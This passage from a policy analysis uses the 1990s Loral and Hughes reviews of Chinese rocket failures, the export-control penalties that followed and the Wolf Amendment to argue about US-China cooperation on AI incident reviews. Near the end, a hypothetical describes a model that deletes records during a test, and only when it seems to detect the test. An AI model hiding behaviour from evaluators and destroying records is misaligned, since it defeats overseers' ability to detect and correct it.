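| Team from several agencies | July 1998 | China may have found the fault sooner, but was unlikely to use this guidance system in future long-range missiles |
| Cox Committee | Published May 1999 | China could adapt the system for a mobile missile, though it would need to be more rugged |

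The CIA's view is less reassuring than it looks because the agency considered only the preliminary report and the spread of missile technology, and did not assess what Chinese engineers might have learned in the meetings.

In the Hughes case, the Cox Committee acknowledged that China's deployed missiles had no fairings and that its future mobile missiles probably wouldn't either, but it thought better fairings might help with submarine-launched missiles or missiles carrying several warheads. John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, wrote in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that Chinese missiles might have become more reliable, but had not gained range, accuracy or the ability to carry more weight.

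The strongest technical dissent came from Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence specialist in Soviet and Chinese missiles who contributed to the Stanford critique. He thought a mobile missile would put too much vibration and acceleration on a guidance system designed for satellite launches. He also pointed out that China had suspected the follow-up frame before the review, and doubted that all its engineers had accepted the official explanation. His doubt is plausible, but Great Wall had ruled out the frame by mid-April. The review probably saved China time, but how much is unknown.

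Greater reliability can matter even if a missile's range stays the same. If China wanted 18 missiles to work, it would need 20 that were 90% reliable or about 26 that were 70% reliable. But none of the assessments linked the advice to a better missile in service. Franklin thought more reliable Chinese satellite rockets were a good outcome, since most of the satellites they launched for paying customers were American-built.

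The reviewers also learned from the Chinese side. Chinese engineers described their guidance system in detail, and the reviewers toured the workshop where Great Wall assembled it. Under Grieco's formula, that knowledge and the safer launches count as American gains, but the official damage assessments mainly covered what China had learned.

### Fines and satellite export rules

Loral settled with the government on 9 January 2002 for $20 million, without admitting or denying the charges. It agreed to pay $14 million over seven years and spend the rest on complying with export law. USINFO's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002) called this the largest fine an American company had paid under the Arms Export Control Act. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation, according to SpaceNews' *Justice Department Declines Further Action*.

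Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled 123 charges on 4 March 2003 for $32 million. The charges covered the Apstar 2 and Intelsat 708 investigations and other dealings with China. SpaceNews reported that $20 million was a cash penalty and that the companies could spend the other $12 million on better compliance.

Loral's agreement with the U.S. Department of State confirmed that helping foreigners with rockets or weapons can require a licence even if all the information is public. The reason is that an expert who chooses the right article for a particular problem also supplies judgement. The Commerce Department rules that cover most AI technology are less strict about published material. If the U.S. government put AI incident reviews under the arms rules instead, an American engineer might need permission to point a Chinese colleague to a published paper.

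According to The Space Review, President Clinton moved export licensing of communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996. On 15 March 1999, Congress's decision to return them to the State Department's munitions list, which covers weapons, took effect. By the end of that year, Johnston and colleagues reported, some foreign customers no longer wanted American satellites, and universities had to register as munitions contractors to apply for licences for their research satellites.

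A French manufacturer began selling satellites that contained no controlled American parts, so China could launch them. The American aerospace industry's trade association estimated that the US share of world satellite exports fell from about three-quarters in 1995 to a quarter in 2005. The association was lobbying for looser rules, and European companies might have gained market share anyway. In a later survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security, space companies reported that export controls had made them less competitive, though many did not understand the rules.

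The government eventually accepted much of this criticism. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that most communications satellites could be taken off the munitions list without harming national security, according to beSpacific's *DOD Announces Release of Report*. Congress allowed the change in January 2013, and most of these satellites returned to Commerce Department control in 2014, though the ban on exporting them to China remained.

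### The Wolf Amendment

Congress restricted scientific cooperation as well. In April 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of NASA's budget, added a clause to a spending law. The clause barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA sites, unless Congress specifically authorised it. Congress has kept renewing the ban, usually called the Wolf Amendment.

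Later versions let NASA proceed if it certifies that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology or data that matters for national or economic security. NASA must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. It has to consult the FBI and send the certification to the congressional committees that control its budget at least 30 days in advance.

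The ban does not cover multilateral work, but officials have sometimes applied it too broadly. In 2013 a NASA centre refused to admit Chinese citizens to an international conference on planets outside the solar system. Some American astronomers threatened a boycott, and Wolf himself said the law did not require the exclusion. NASA reversed the decision, but in September 2025 it barred Chinese citizens with American visas from its buildings and computer networks, citing security.

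A similar law for AI would allow some planned research but would be useless in an emergency. No official could honestly certify that a detailed incident review posed no risk, and a bank under attack could not wait 30 days for help. Congress would need to exempt urgent warnings in advance.

### Lunar data and collision warnings

The two countries still exchange some space information. In 2019 NASA used a lunar orbiter to photograph the landing site of China's Chang'e 4 spacecraft on the far side of the Moon, after the two space agencies exchanged data about the mission, and made its observations public. In 2021 the agencies exchanged orbital data for their spacecraft at Mars to avoid a collision.

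NASA also told Congress in 2023 that it intended to let NASA-funded researchers apply for Moon rocks that China had brought back. In April 2025 China chose seven institutions that could borrow samples, including Brown University and Stony Brook University. This exchange was easy to defend in Washington because the Americans got most of the scientific benefit.

Collision warnings are a closer match for AI incident notices. The US military has sent them to Chinese satellite operators for years. In October 2025, NASA official Alvin Drew said that China's space agency had for the first time contacted NASA about a possible collision. He said it offered to move its satellite while NASA's stayed on course, which didn't require either agency to explain how its satellite worked.

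The practice is still patchy. In December 2025 SpaceX complained that a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch had passed about 200 metres from one of its Starlink satellites without coordination. The Chinese launch company replied that the close approach came nearly 48 hours after the satellite separated from its rocket. The two companies evidently needed to agree who was responsible for a warning after the launch.

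### Two readings for AI incident reviews

Suppose a Chinese laboratory's model deletes records during a test, and the laboratory blames a broken logging program. American engineers at a joint agency notice that the records disappear only when the model seems to detect the test. They could point this out and ask for an explanation, or they could spend a month in Beijing improving the laboratory's tests and training.

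A realist could reasonably use the rocket cases to argue against both asking questions about a Chinese investigation and working on it side by side. Even a pointed question can redirect a stalled investigation, as one about the follow-up frame did. Working side by side teaches more, because Chinese engineers could learn better methods and use them on other models, including ones that carry out cyberattacks.

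Opponents of exclusion can reply that China advanced anyway. It sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003, landed on the far side of the Moon in 2019, finished its own space station in 2022 and made more than 80 orbital launches in 2025. American companies lost satellite sales, and American scientists lost contact with a major space programme.

China's launch record supports both arguments. The Congressional Research Service counted 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 through 2002. That run began just after the Loral review, so American advice may have contributed to it, as may the tighter quality control China introduced after its failures. China's later achievements, which came after years of restrictions, are better evidence that exclusion could not keep it from becoming a leading space power. But nobody knows whether it would have advanced faster with American help. The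 restrictions hurt its launch business because most commercial satellites contained American parts.

The safest way for an AI agency to help would be to let American experts ask questions about a Chinese accident without redesigning the Chinese system. Their questions would still reveal some information, so officials should approve the scope of the questioning before an accident happens, when no company is in a hurry. Loral was in a hurry to finish its review by 10 May because it had to decide whether to launch another satellite on a Chinese rocket.

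Those officials would also need to understand the technology. In 1995 a Commerce Department official approved Hughes's disclosures about the fairing because he thought it was part of the satellite. It was actually part of the rocket, which his department had no authority over, and he had not consulted the Defense or State Department. An AI agency could make the same mistake if an official approved a "safety test" without knowing that its prompts also made a model better at hacking.
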